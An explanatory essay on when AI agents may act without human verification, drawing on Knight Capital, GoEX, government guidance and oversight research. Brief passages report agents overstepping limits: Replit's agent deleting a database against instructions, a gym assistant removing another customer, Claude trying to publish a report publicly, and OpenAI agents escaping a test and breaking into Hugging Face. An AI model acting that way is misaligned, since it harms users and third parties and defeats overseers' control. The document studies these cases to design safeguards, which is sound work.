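The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, described the causes in an October 2013 order. Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function, unused for years, that sent out orders until other code stopped it. Knight had since removed that other code, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched the function on. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. While handling 212 customer orders,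 Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's staff were watching, but they made the problem worse. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Later, while looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

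The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no system would stop orders that exceeded it. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. At the average rate of trading, the account would have reached $2 million in about a second, so enforcing the limit would have prevented almost all of the loss, even with the same faulty program.

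The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached the market and block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. In 2013, American exchanges also began to prevent trades in individual stocks at prices too far from recent ones, a protection that did not depend on brokers.

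Under the rule, a trading program may send millions of orders that no person has seen, provided that another system can refuse them. Brokers must review their controls regularly, but they don't have to prove that the program fails less than once in some number of orders. The limits can be wrong or badly maintained, and losses can still occur within them. But a limit of $2 million is far easier to test than everything a trading program might do.

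### How an AI agent differs

The amount of evidence that the machines were reliable varied enormously.

| Machine | What it may do alone | Main evidence when people first relied on it | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Shut the reactor down | Engineering analysis and testing | An unnecessary shutdown is nearly always safe |
| Waymo taxi | Drive passengers in certain areas | About 6 million local test miles, but no proof about deaths | The car can stop, and it stays in mapped areas |
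| IDx-DR | Refer a patient or recommend a retest | A trial with 819 analysed results | The device excludes high-risk patients, and others return in a year |
| Trading program | Send orders to the market | No required failure rate | Separate systems can block its orders |

In all four cases, people had defined what the machine could do and decided what should happen when it could not continue safely. The reactor shuts down, the taxi stops, the eye device gives no result and the broker's system blocks the order. These responses are imperfect, but people could examine each one in advance without predicting every way the machine might go wrong. They could also compare the machine with a known alternative, such as human driving or leaving patients untested.

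A general-purpose AI agent has no such short list of actions. An agent that can run any command on a computer can delete files, send data to a stranger or change who has access to an account, and it can combine these actions in ways nobody has tested. The 3/n bound applies to such an agent only for the mix of actions in the record. If 30,000 clean actions include 29,990 file edits and ten changes to a live database, the bound for database changes is about 26%.

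The agent also has no single safe state. It can safely stop while cleaning up old branches, but not when it has copied half of a company's customer records to a new system and switched off the old one. Depending on the situation, it may be best to finish, reverse the earlier steps, or stop and ask, and choosing between these takes the kind of judgement that may have just failed.

Planted instructions make the comparison worse, because an agent's past failure rate says little about what happens when attackers try something new.

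Unlike cars and reactors, agents produce evidence quickly. A company whose agents issue 5,000 refunds a day can collect 30,000 results in six days, and it can measure its employees' error rate on the same work. If such an agent can only issue refunds, and separate software rejects any refund above $100, it resembles the trading program or the eye device much more than it resembles a general-purpose agent. The same model with unrestricted access to the company's computers would be just as capable, but its refund record would be very weak evidence about what else it might do.

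## Under what conditions may an agent make a change that nobody has verified?

If a model may issue small refunds without human verification but may not run arbitrary commands, most of the reasons for the difference must lie outside the model.

An agent can reasonably make a state change that nobody has verified if eight conditions hold:

1. Somebody can undo the effect, or the loss has a cap that its owner can afford.
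2. Something other than the model enforces the limits.
3. Somebody would notice an error while there was still time to undo it.
4. The user's authorisation covers this action.
5. Somebody has measured the failure rate for this kind of action, this version of the agent and this setting.
6. Any check that replaces the human one is at least as good.
7. The agent's total actions and spending have a cap.
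8. A named person can stop the agent and answers for what it does.

How strictly each condition applies depends on the others. For instance, if losses are capped at a low level, a rough estimate of the failure rate is enough. If an action fails a condition, its owner can redesign the action, for example by making a deletion take effect only after 30 days.

### Undoing a mistake or capping the loss

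If a change can be fully undone, the severity of an error is limited to the cost of the repair plus any harm done in the meantime. A cap on the damage also limits severity. In either case, the owner can judge whether the worst possible loss is severe enough to justify a human check. Without an undo or a cap, the owner can't tell from the failure rate alone whether a check is needed, even if that rate is very low.

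In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed relying on undo at a time when people usually read an agent's code or commands before running them. They argued that judging the result is often easier, just as tasting a cake is easier than checking its recipe, though they thought the reverse might be true of an audit report. Their software, also called GoEX, ran the agent's action and then let the user keep or reverse it. If an action could not be undone, the software restricted what the agent could reach. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account.

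### How to make a deletion reversible

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the accounts of customers who have not logged in for five years, and expects about 3,000 such accounts. Engineers can combine several standard methods to limit the damage from a mistake.

The first condition is that the agent has narrow credentials. It gets its own login, which expires after an hour. It can mark customer records as deleted, but it can't erase them, change other tables or reach the backups. GoEX chose credentials by searching the user's request for the name of a service, so a request to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, gave the agent credentials for Slack only. This method was crude, because "tell Ana on Slack that I'm at the bank" could also give it credentials for the user's bank.

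The next step is a dry run, in which the command lists the records it would change without changing them. If the list has 41,000 accounts instead of the expected 3,000, a simple program can stop the job. Patil and colleagues suggested that online services offer such previews, so that users could approve the outcome instead of the command. A preview can still miss effects in other systems, such as the cancellation of a subscription by a billing program when an account disappears.

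The engineers then take a snapshot, a copy of the data from before the change. Restoring the whole snapshot would also erase everything recorded since. If the agent ran at nine and somebody noticed the mistake at noon, the company would lose three hours of new orders. Saving the affected records separately avoids this.

Databases can also group changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. GoEX could hold a transaction open until the user accepted or cancelled it. Cancelling was guaranteed to restore the earlier state, but holding the transaction open slowed the database and could make other users wait.

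Alternatively, GoEX had the model write a second command to reverse the first. Other users didn't have to wait, but the reversal could be wrong, so GoEX first tested both commands on a small imitation of the database, which the model also wrote. If the model got the link between accounts and orders wrong, it might make the same mistake in both commands and the imitation, and the test would pass. Patil and colleagues did not measure how often model-written reversals worked.

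With delayed deletion, the marked accounts disappear from view but stay in storage for 30 days, during which one command can restore them. A separate program then erases them.

By that time, some effects may have spread beyond the database. If the billing program has cancelled 40 subscriptions, restoring the account records won't restart the subscriptions. The company needs compensating transactions, which are new actions that offset the old ones, such as starting a new subscription and crediting the customer for the gap. These repair most of the damage, but they can't, for example, take back a cancellation notice the customer may already have received.

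GoEX kept a table of actions and their reversals, and recorded whether each reversal had worked, so that the model could be "wrong at most once". One error might be acceptable with a chat message, but not with the only copy of a company's customer records. Developers who wanted a guarantee could fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

Finally, the engineers use a gradual rollout and a rate limit. The agent marks 10 accounts on the first day, 100 on the second and at most 500 a day after that, so the job takes eight days. If the agent has misread "five years" as "five months", customers will probably complain before it finishes.

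### Where undo fails

These methods work inside systems the company controls. The sender of an email can't make the recipient forget it. After a leak, a company can replace a stolen password but can't retrieve data a stranger has copied. Recovering a payment to a stranger depends on the bank or the stranger's cooperation. Physical effects, such as those of a drug a patient has swallowed, may be permanent.

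The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, adds changes that create obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Other people's interests can also prevent an agent from undoing a change. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant booking gym classes in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

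A company can sometimes delay an irreversible action. For example, it might hold outgoing messages for an hour, but this helps only if a person or a program checks them in that time. Otherwise, the company has to limit the possible loss. This is easy with money but hard with confidential data, because a single message can contain the whole customer list.

Anthropic treats leaks as a special case. Claude Code's automated reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. On Anthropic's harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

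### Limits that the agent cannot change

An instruction such as "never refund more than $40" works only if the model follows it. Jason Lemkin clearly told Replit's agent not to change anything, and it deleted his database anyway. IMDA therefore recommends that companies block forbidden actions in the surrounding software instead of asking the agent to avoid them.

One of IMDA's examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Separate secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so it can't leak them. It might still make mistakes without exceeding the transfer limit. This is the company's own description of its system, not an independent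 test.

Limits do little to constrain an agent that can edit them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends preventing agents from changing their own privileges or altering their logs. It also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker could exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

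Greater capability can make limits harder to enforce. Shavit and colleagues describe how an agent that is allowed to send email could persuade a person to take an action that the agent itself is forbidden to take. In a less deliberate case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated reviewer stopped the attempt. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test before they broke into Hugging Face. Limits that held for one model therefore need to be tested again with a stronger one. IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the controls work.

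Agents can also repeat a mistake, so a limit on each action isn't enough. A post on EngX, an online community for engineers, recommends also limiting how much an agent can change in one run and how fast it can act. Otherwise, an agent that can refund at most $40 could split a forbidden $400 refund into ten. The payment system therefore needs caps per customer and per day, which should cover all copies of the agent together. Then

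worst total loss = daily cap × days until somebody stops the agent

With a cap of $2,000 a day and three days to notice a problem, the company can lose at most $6,000, even if a shared flaw makes every copy fail at once.

### Noticing an error in time

If r is the share of errors that somebody notices and reverses in time,

errors that last = N × p × (1 − r)

This has the same form as the formula for a human check, with r in place of the catch rate d. Auditing reversible actions can therefore provide much of the benefit of approving them beforehand, without delaying correct ones, although an error can still do harm until somebody reverses it.

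Suppose that each week, people notice half of the wrongly deleted accounts that are still undiscovered. Keeping deleted accounts for seven days would then save 50% of the wrongly deleted ones, and keeping them for 30 days would save 95%. The right period depends on how often people use the records. A customer who logs in once a year to download a tax statement will probably discover the deletion too late in either case.

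A change also gets harder to undo as other people and systems act on it. If a wrong stock figure leads a purchasing system to order 900 chairs, correcting the figure won't cancel the order.

IMDA also describes how Dayos, a business software company, lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT requests without an engineer. These are requests that Dayos considers minor and fully reversible, such as resetting a password or granting access to a system. The user confirms the agent's proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample of the actions every two weeks. Two weeks may be fine for a password reset but seems long for granting access. If the agent mistakenly gives somebody access to confidential files, that person could read them the same day, and removing the access later would not undo this.

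### What the user has authorised

The actions an agent's software permits can be quite different from those its user has authorised. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on a company's computers. An employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes records of network traffic. The software permitted the deletion, but the employee who asked for it was not entitled to order it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

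In the gym case, the user had asked for a class, not for the agent to remove another customer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called this an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. Asking the user first would not have been enough, because the place on the waiting list belonged to somebody else. The gym's software should have blocked the change even if the user had approved it.

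An earlier approval can also seem to cover actions that the user didn't approve. A user of CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, might allow a command that downloads documentation. If CodeBuddy later issues a similar command that also writes an unexpected file, it can ask for approval again.

Shavit and colleagues suggest that when the user's wishes are unclear, the agent should choose the least disruptive action that achieves the goal. For example, an agent asked to clean up old branches would delete only the local ones. A more capable model should be better at recognising when the user's wishes are unclear, but it can't find out what the user wants if nothing in the conversation or the files reveals it.

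### Evidence and replacement checks

The failure rate has to be measured on the same kind of action, with the same version of the agent and in a similar setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing each part of a job separately, starting with high-risk actions such as payments if there are too many parts to test. But an agent can do every part well and still combine them badly, so they also recommend testing the whole job in conditions as close as possible to real use.

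An automated reviewer that replaces a person should be compared with the check that person would actually have made. Anthropic's auto mode easily beat distracted testers, but it may not beat an attentive user looking for scope errors in their own project.

"At least as good" can also be a low standard. A reviewer that catches 20% of errors is better than a tester who catches 13.6%, but it still misses four in five. This condition only ensures that removing the person doesn't make the check worse. If the check was already poor, safety has to come from the ability to undo the change, the caps and the other conditions.

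The replacement should also fail safely. Shavit and colleagues warn that a planted instruction that hijacks an agent might also hijack the model that monitors it. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if the approval system breaks down or no reviewer is available.

### Who can stop the agent?

Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for any uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. That person or organisation also needs the power to stop the agent. Someone held responsible without that power risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

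A stop command should also reach any agents that the first one has started, and none of them should be able to block it. Shavit and colleagues suggest having agents pause periodically until a person reauthorises them, so that they don't keep running after everyone has forgotten about them.

People might hesitate to shut everything down because doing so can be costly. EngX recommends a "safe mode" that stops an agent from sending messages or changing records but lets it go on drafting and summarising. It also recommends practising the switch. A rehearsal might reveal, for example, that the only employee with the necessary password is on holiday.

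### What a better model changes

A better model mainly helps with two of the conditions, the failure rate and the user's authorisation, because it makes fewer mistakes and is probably better at judging what the user meant. But the fifth condition requires a *measured* failure rate, and the company has less evidence about a new model than about the one it replaces. The new agent may therefore be safer for some time before the company has as much evidence of its safety as it had for the old one.

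Better models can also be better reviewers and may notice errors in logs sooner. They can help build safeguards by writing a program that restores deleted records or by finding an action that nobody has set a limit on. But once people have tested such a safeguard, it will protect them whether the model is weak or strong.

Other conditions depend on the agent's environment. A more capable model doesn't change whether the bank will return a payment, how long the database keeps deleted records or whether anyone is on duty at night.

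### Five actions

The same agent could be free to take one of these actions and need approval for another.

| Action | Main difficulty | Can the agent act without human verification? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Unsaved work, or an automatic release | Yes, if releasing the change is a separate step |
| Refund $40 | Repeated mistakes and fraud | Yes, with caps |
| Email 10,000 customers | Nobody can recall the messages | No, but one approval can cover all of them |
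| Drop a production table | Lost data or an outage | No, except on a disposable copy |
| Change a drug dose | Harm to a patient | No, except for a narrow device with strict limits |

Version control makes the edit reversible, although an edit that overwrites uncommitted work may be permanent. A sandbox can confine the agent to one project, and automatic tests and a later review can help people notice errors. But if saving the file automatically releases it to customers, the agent is changing a live system, and the case for skipping verification is much weaker.

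A $40 refund may be impossible to recover, but the loss is small. A $2 review that catches half the errors is worth paying for only if the agent gets more than 1 in 10 refunds wrong. By the 3/n bound, about 30 correct refunds in a row are enough to show that it doesn't. A company would want more evidence, partly because customers may learn which stories persuade the agent. If the payment system allows one refund per order, sends it only to the original card and stops at $2,000 a day, fraud can cause only limited losses before it shows up in the daily accounts.

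The email to 10,000 customers fails the first condition, because nobody can recall it and a wrong price or a private detail could do a lot of harm. One person can also check the text and the recipient list in a few minutes. The software can then send 100 messages and wait for complaints before it sends the rest. This works only if everybody gets the same text. If the agent writes 10,000 different emails, a person who approves one learns little about the others.

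Dropping a table deletes it and all its data. On a live system, the agent shouldn't have a login that can do this. It could instead propose renaming the table. If any program still used the table, the program would fail immediately, and somebody could restore the name in seconds. A person should still check the proposal first, because even a short outage could be expensive, and companies drop live tables so rarely that skipping the check would save almost nothing. On a disposable test copy, dropping a table is harmless as long as the agent's login can't reach the real database.

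If an agent changes a patient's dose and a nurse gives the drug an hour later, people have only that hour to catch a mistake before it reaches the patient, and symptoms may then take days to appear. An agent that rarely fails on average may also fail much more often for some patients, such as those with kidney disease. A general-purpose agent should therefore propose the dose and leave the decision to a clinician. But some insulin pumps already adjust doses every few minutes without anyone approving each change. They control one drug, measure the patient's glucose continuously and work within set limits, so they can meet conditions that a hospital's general-purpose agent can't.

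### What governments and companies recommend

Governments and companies have published similar criteria for when a person should approve an agent's action. Singapore launched the first version of its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. OpenAI (2026) has described its rules for using Codex, its coding agent, within the company.

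| Source | When a person should approve |
|---|---|
| IMDA | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any others that the user chooses |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | High-stakes actions, after several agents have also agreed |
| Shavit and colleagues | Decisions too important to risk even a small chance of error, such as a large irreversible transfer |
| OpenAI, for Codex | Higher-risk actions outside the sandbox, and connections to unfamiliar websites |
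| Anthropic, for Claude Code | High-stakes changes to live infrastructure |

These criteria mainly concern consequences, and none specifies a failure rate low enough to stop requiring approval. Shavit and colleagues left open how the need for approval should depend on a model's measured reliability. All five sources also recommend or use some combination of technical limits, monitoring and approval rather than approval alone.

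The sources disagree about how much risk an agent should handle. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives, including eliminating a repetitive process. Dayos similarly keeps its agent from handling the riskiest IT requests, about 10% of the total. OpenAI is more permissive and lets its automated reviewer approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

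The agencies' caution makes sense for their main readers, who run government systems and critical infrastructure, where a failure can do enormous harm. It is harder to justify for a programmer working on a disposable copy of a project. The agencies' proposal to have several agents approve moderate-stakes actions is weaker than it sounds, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

IMDA accepts that people can't supervise every step once a company has many agents, and recommends monitoring how well human reviewers check the steps that matter. It suggests treating a low rejection rate or very quick responses from reviewers as possible signs of careless approval. Both could also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Showing reviewers a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its testers, would more directly measure how often they catch dangerous requests.

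### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving an agent more access and independence in stages, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce its role. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* likewise advises increasing autonomy in security work only as confidence and assurance mature.

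Suppose a company starts by having a person approve every refund an agent proposes. After 300 correct proposals in a row, the company can be fairly confident that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. It lets the agent issue refunds of up to $40 without approval and audits a random sample. By then, the company believes the agent's true error rate is about 1 in 1,000.

If the agent makes 1 error per 1,000 refunds, there is about a one in four chance of an error in the next 300 audited refunds, so one error isn't very worrying. Three or more would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the company should go back to approving each refund until it finds the cause. A single serious violation, such as an attempt to get around the payment limit, is enough to justify a response. The software can then restrict the agent's permissions automatically, which the agencies also recommend.

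When a new model arrives, the company can have it propose refunds without issuing any while the old model keeps handling requests. People can then examine the cases where their decisions differ. This quickly provides results from real requests, but people will miss errors that both models make.

Withdrawing an agent's autonomy also requires people who can do its work. Shavit and colleagues imagine a bank whose loan approval agent usually fails on 1% of applications, which a few employees handle. If every copy of the agent fails at once, those employees can't keep up and lending stops. A company whose agent issues 5,000 refunds a day would need about 167 hours of human work per day to review each one for two minutes. Unless it has kept enough trained staff to do that, most of its customers will have to wait if it withdraws the agent's autonomy.

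## Should a person verify some actions however reliable the system is?

Suppose a city's housing office uses an agent to decide which tenants lose their rent subsidy. The agent is right 9,999 times in 10,000, far more often than the caseworkers were, and checking each decision would cost more than it saved. A tenant who loses the subsidy may still want to know who made the decision, how to challenge it and why a computer had the right to decide, and making the agent more accurate would not answer those questions.

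People who want a human to decide however reliable the system is mostly give four reasons: somebody must be answerable for what happens, the people affected must be able to contest it, some choices belong to particular people or institutions, and skills and control are hard to regain once given up. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but not all of them require a person to approve each action beforehand. Rules set in advance and a review afterwards might serve just as well.

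### Someone has to answer for it

Nobody can sue an AI agent, sack it or call it before an inquiry. If a caseworker has to sign every decision, people can hold the caseworker responsible, but that may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails protects the technology's reputation.

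One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct it. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type because of icing, but not yet on this plane. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots. The certification rules also put the focus on the pilots, since they treated an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot the specified time to take over.

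In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while the software was driving. The driver had been glancing down, so may have deserved some of the blame.

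The few famous accidents Elish chose can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The paper also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of knowing it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Approval adds accountability only if the approver has the time, information and authority to refuse. The housing office could instead make its director responsible for everything the agent decides, much as an employer can be liable for employees' mistakes without having approved each action. The director chose the agent and can switch it off, so the person responsible would have more control over it than a caseworker who signed 200 letters a day.

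### A chance to object

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The GDPR therefore requires some human involvement by default, but where it allows full automation, it relies largely on review after the decision.

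Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that this puts the burden on people who have already suffered the harm. Many of them won't know they can ask for a review or won't have the means to do so, and the remedy may come too late to help much, as when a tenant wins an appeal six months after an eviction.

The housing office could prevent this without having a person approve every decision. It could write to the tenant, wait 30 days before stopping the payments, and hold a hearing for anyone who objects. People would then decide the contested cases before any harm occurred. Caseworkers could also check a sample of the uncontested decisions to protect tenants who never open the letter.

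Some actions, such as arresting a suspect or removing a child from a violent home, can't be announced in advance because a warning would defeat their purpose or a delay would be dangerous. The people affected can't object in time, so a person with the power to refuse should examine the case first. This argument for prior approval depends on how quickly and severely a decision affects someone, so it would apply even to a very accurate system.

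### Decisions that belong to someone

A computer can legitimately issue a fine for filing a tax return late without human review, because a legislature set the deadline and the amount. A prison sentence is different because no legislature can list everything a judge ought to weigh. Green describes officials such as judges and social workers as having two conflicting duties, to treat everyone by the same rules and to respond to each person's circumstances, with no objectively correct balance between them. If people dispute the right balance, nobody can measure an agent's error rate without first deciding what it should be.

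However, having a judge pass sentence doesn't settle how much a program influences it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges consult the program when sentencing provided that they used their own discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the scores unless they sometimes change a sentence, and in those cases the program partly determines the sentence.

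Consent is a clearer case. An agent might predict almost perfectly which patients would agree to an operation, but a surgeon still has to ask, because the patient's permission makes the operation acceptable and a more accurate prediction can't replace it. This approval has to come beforehand, but from the patient rather than from a hospital employee looking for errors. People can also consent to a class of actions in advance, as they do when they set up a standing order at a bank.

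On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American account of the meeting includes no level of reliability at which a machine could take over that decision. Rules set in advance would be a poor substitute for human control because they would commit a country to launch in circumstances that nobody had foreseen, and a review after the launch would be worthless.

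Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give a different reason for human control of such weapons. In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered that the alarm was false only when they compared different warning systems. Unlike the position that Biden and Xi took, this argument depends on the risk of computer error, so it would weaken if the computers became more accurate.

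One could reach the same position by weighing the consequences, since a mistaken launch would do so much harm that almost any check is worth having. The two leaders did not say which reason persuaded them. Their statement was a political commitment that neither defined "control" nor included a way to verify it. A president with a few minutes to respond to a computer's warning would formally be in control, but might be in much the same position as Elish's operators.

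### Skills and control that are hard to regain

Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. Elish reports that loss of skill may have been a main reason they failed to carry out a fairly simple recovery. A company or a government that hands its work to agents could lose skills in the same way, even if the agents rarely fail.

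Approving an agent's actions would do little to prevent this, just as a pilot who confirmed each of the autopilot's moves still wouldn't be flying. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, pilots are encouraged to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. The housing office could likewise give each caseworker a few real cases a week to decide before seeing the agent's answer. This might also make the caseworkers better reviewers, since Green cites experiments in which people worked better with algorithms after making a preliminary decision themselves. If the agent is usually right, its answer could stand unless a disagreement revealed a mistake, so the practice would not harm tenants.

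Losing control is harder to guard against, because it can happen without any single approval being wrong. An organisation can approve a thousand sensible steps, each of which moves a little more of its work to agents, and end up unable to do without them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, raises a similar concern about human extinction. Developers can identify and exclude individual harmful actions, Osogami argues, but nobody can be certain whether a sequence of thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised for some goal is harmful.

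Osogami therefore wants regulators to limit how many actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row if experience has shown that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk. The limit rises as evidence accumulates. People would still be involved regularly, but they wouldn't have to approve every action.

The assumption that individual actions are harmless is doubtful for today's agents, since one command can delete a live database. The rule also infers the safety of longer sequences from a record of shorter ones. If an agent would misuse its freedom only after 10,000 steps, a perfect record at 9,999 would be misleading. Still, the proposal addresses a weakness of step-by-step approval, since a reviewer who looks at one action at a time may never see the combined effect of many.

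### Should some agents never exist?

Mitchell and colleagues would entirely rule out agents that can write and run new code. They work at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the year after they wrote the paper. These agents are at the top of their five-level scale. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue, but developers still decide which tools exist.

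The researchers considered how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, would be affected as agents became more autonomous. They expected some benefits to grow, such as the range of tasks an agent could help with. But the risks to privacy, safety and security also grew as people gave up control, and the researchers found no clear benefit that required full autonomy. They accept semi-autonomous agents, over which people retain some control.

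How much this position forbids depends on the definition of a fully autonomous agent. Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sandbox is at the top of their scale because it writes and runs code, but it seems to be acceptable because it does so within constraints. The review *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, so its definition is evidently stricter than the top level of that scale.

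They want working overrides and clear limits on what an agent can do, but they don't demand that people approve every action. A company can provide these safeguards without reading each command. The analysis is qualitative, so it can't establish how much risk a given restriction removes, or when a person's own mistakes would outweigh that reduction.

In a Knight First Amendment Institute paper on levels of autonomy, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang propose instead that developers choose a level for each agent and prove that the agent stays at it. The levels depend on the user's role. If a user wants a report on the economic effects of AI, for example, the user at the lowest level is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, and a consultant advises it on its plan and sources. The agent contacts an approver only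 when it needs something, such as a password or permission for a consequential step. An observer receives the finished report and has no control except an emergency off-switch.

Feng and his co-authors propose that an outside body issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit evidence that the agent never exceeds that level, and the body would run its own tests. The certificate would have to be renewed if the agent were given a new tool or used in a new setting. The evidence would show how much the agent involves its user but not whether its actions are safe, though the researchers suggest that it could form part of a broader safety case.

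They are less strict than Mitchell and colleagues about the highest level of autonomy. They think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but would consider it where an agent can't affect the outside world or where human intervention makes the results worse. But their suggested test is in tension with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Testers would start with no human help and add help until the agent passed, so a more capable agent could receive a higher level by succeeding alone.

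*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a framework that requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for each step up in autonomy. This is a design rule, not a finding about how much testing is enough.

### When the required check is empty

Green doubts that requiring human oversight helps much. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official papers on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches.

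| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by a machine | 20 | A token human signature gets around the restriction |
| Insist that a person keeps discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely help |

The evidence for these objections comes from other people's research. London police judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode a program's advice to release defendants, which kept more people in jail. In some studies, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, though policymakers hope explanations will help reviewers.

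Green also argues that having a person involved makes a bad system seem acceptable and shifts the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks responsibility lay mainly with the people who bought and sold the system.

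This research mostly concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and it predates today's agents. It also includes exceptions, such as a study of a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The catch-rate experiments described earlier give some support to Green's pessimism, but they also suggest that how well a reviewer checks depends heavily on what the reviewer has to judge.

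Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If officials would trust an algorithm only with someone constantly correcting it, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

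With this approach, the most important decision people make is which system to use, rather than what to do in each case. It would suit the housing office, where the rules change slowly and the decisions affect people who never agreed to the arrangement. A software team that changes models every two months could hardly hold a public review for each change, but it needs one less if its agent's mistakes affect only its own project.

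### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act also puts more weight on the ability to intervene than on prior approval. Its rule on human oversight, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

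Only one paragraph of Article 14 requires confirmation before anyone acts. If a system identifies a person remotely, for example from a camera image, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm, as in the Detroit arrest.

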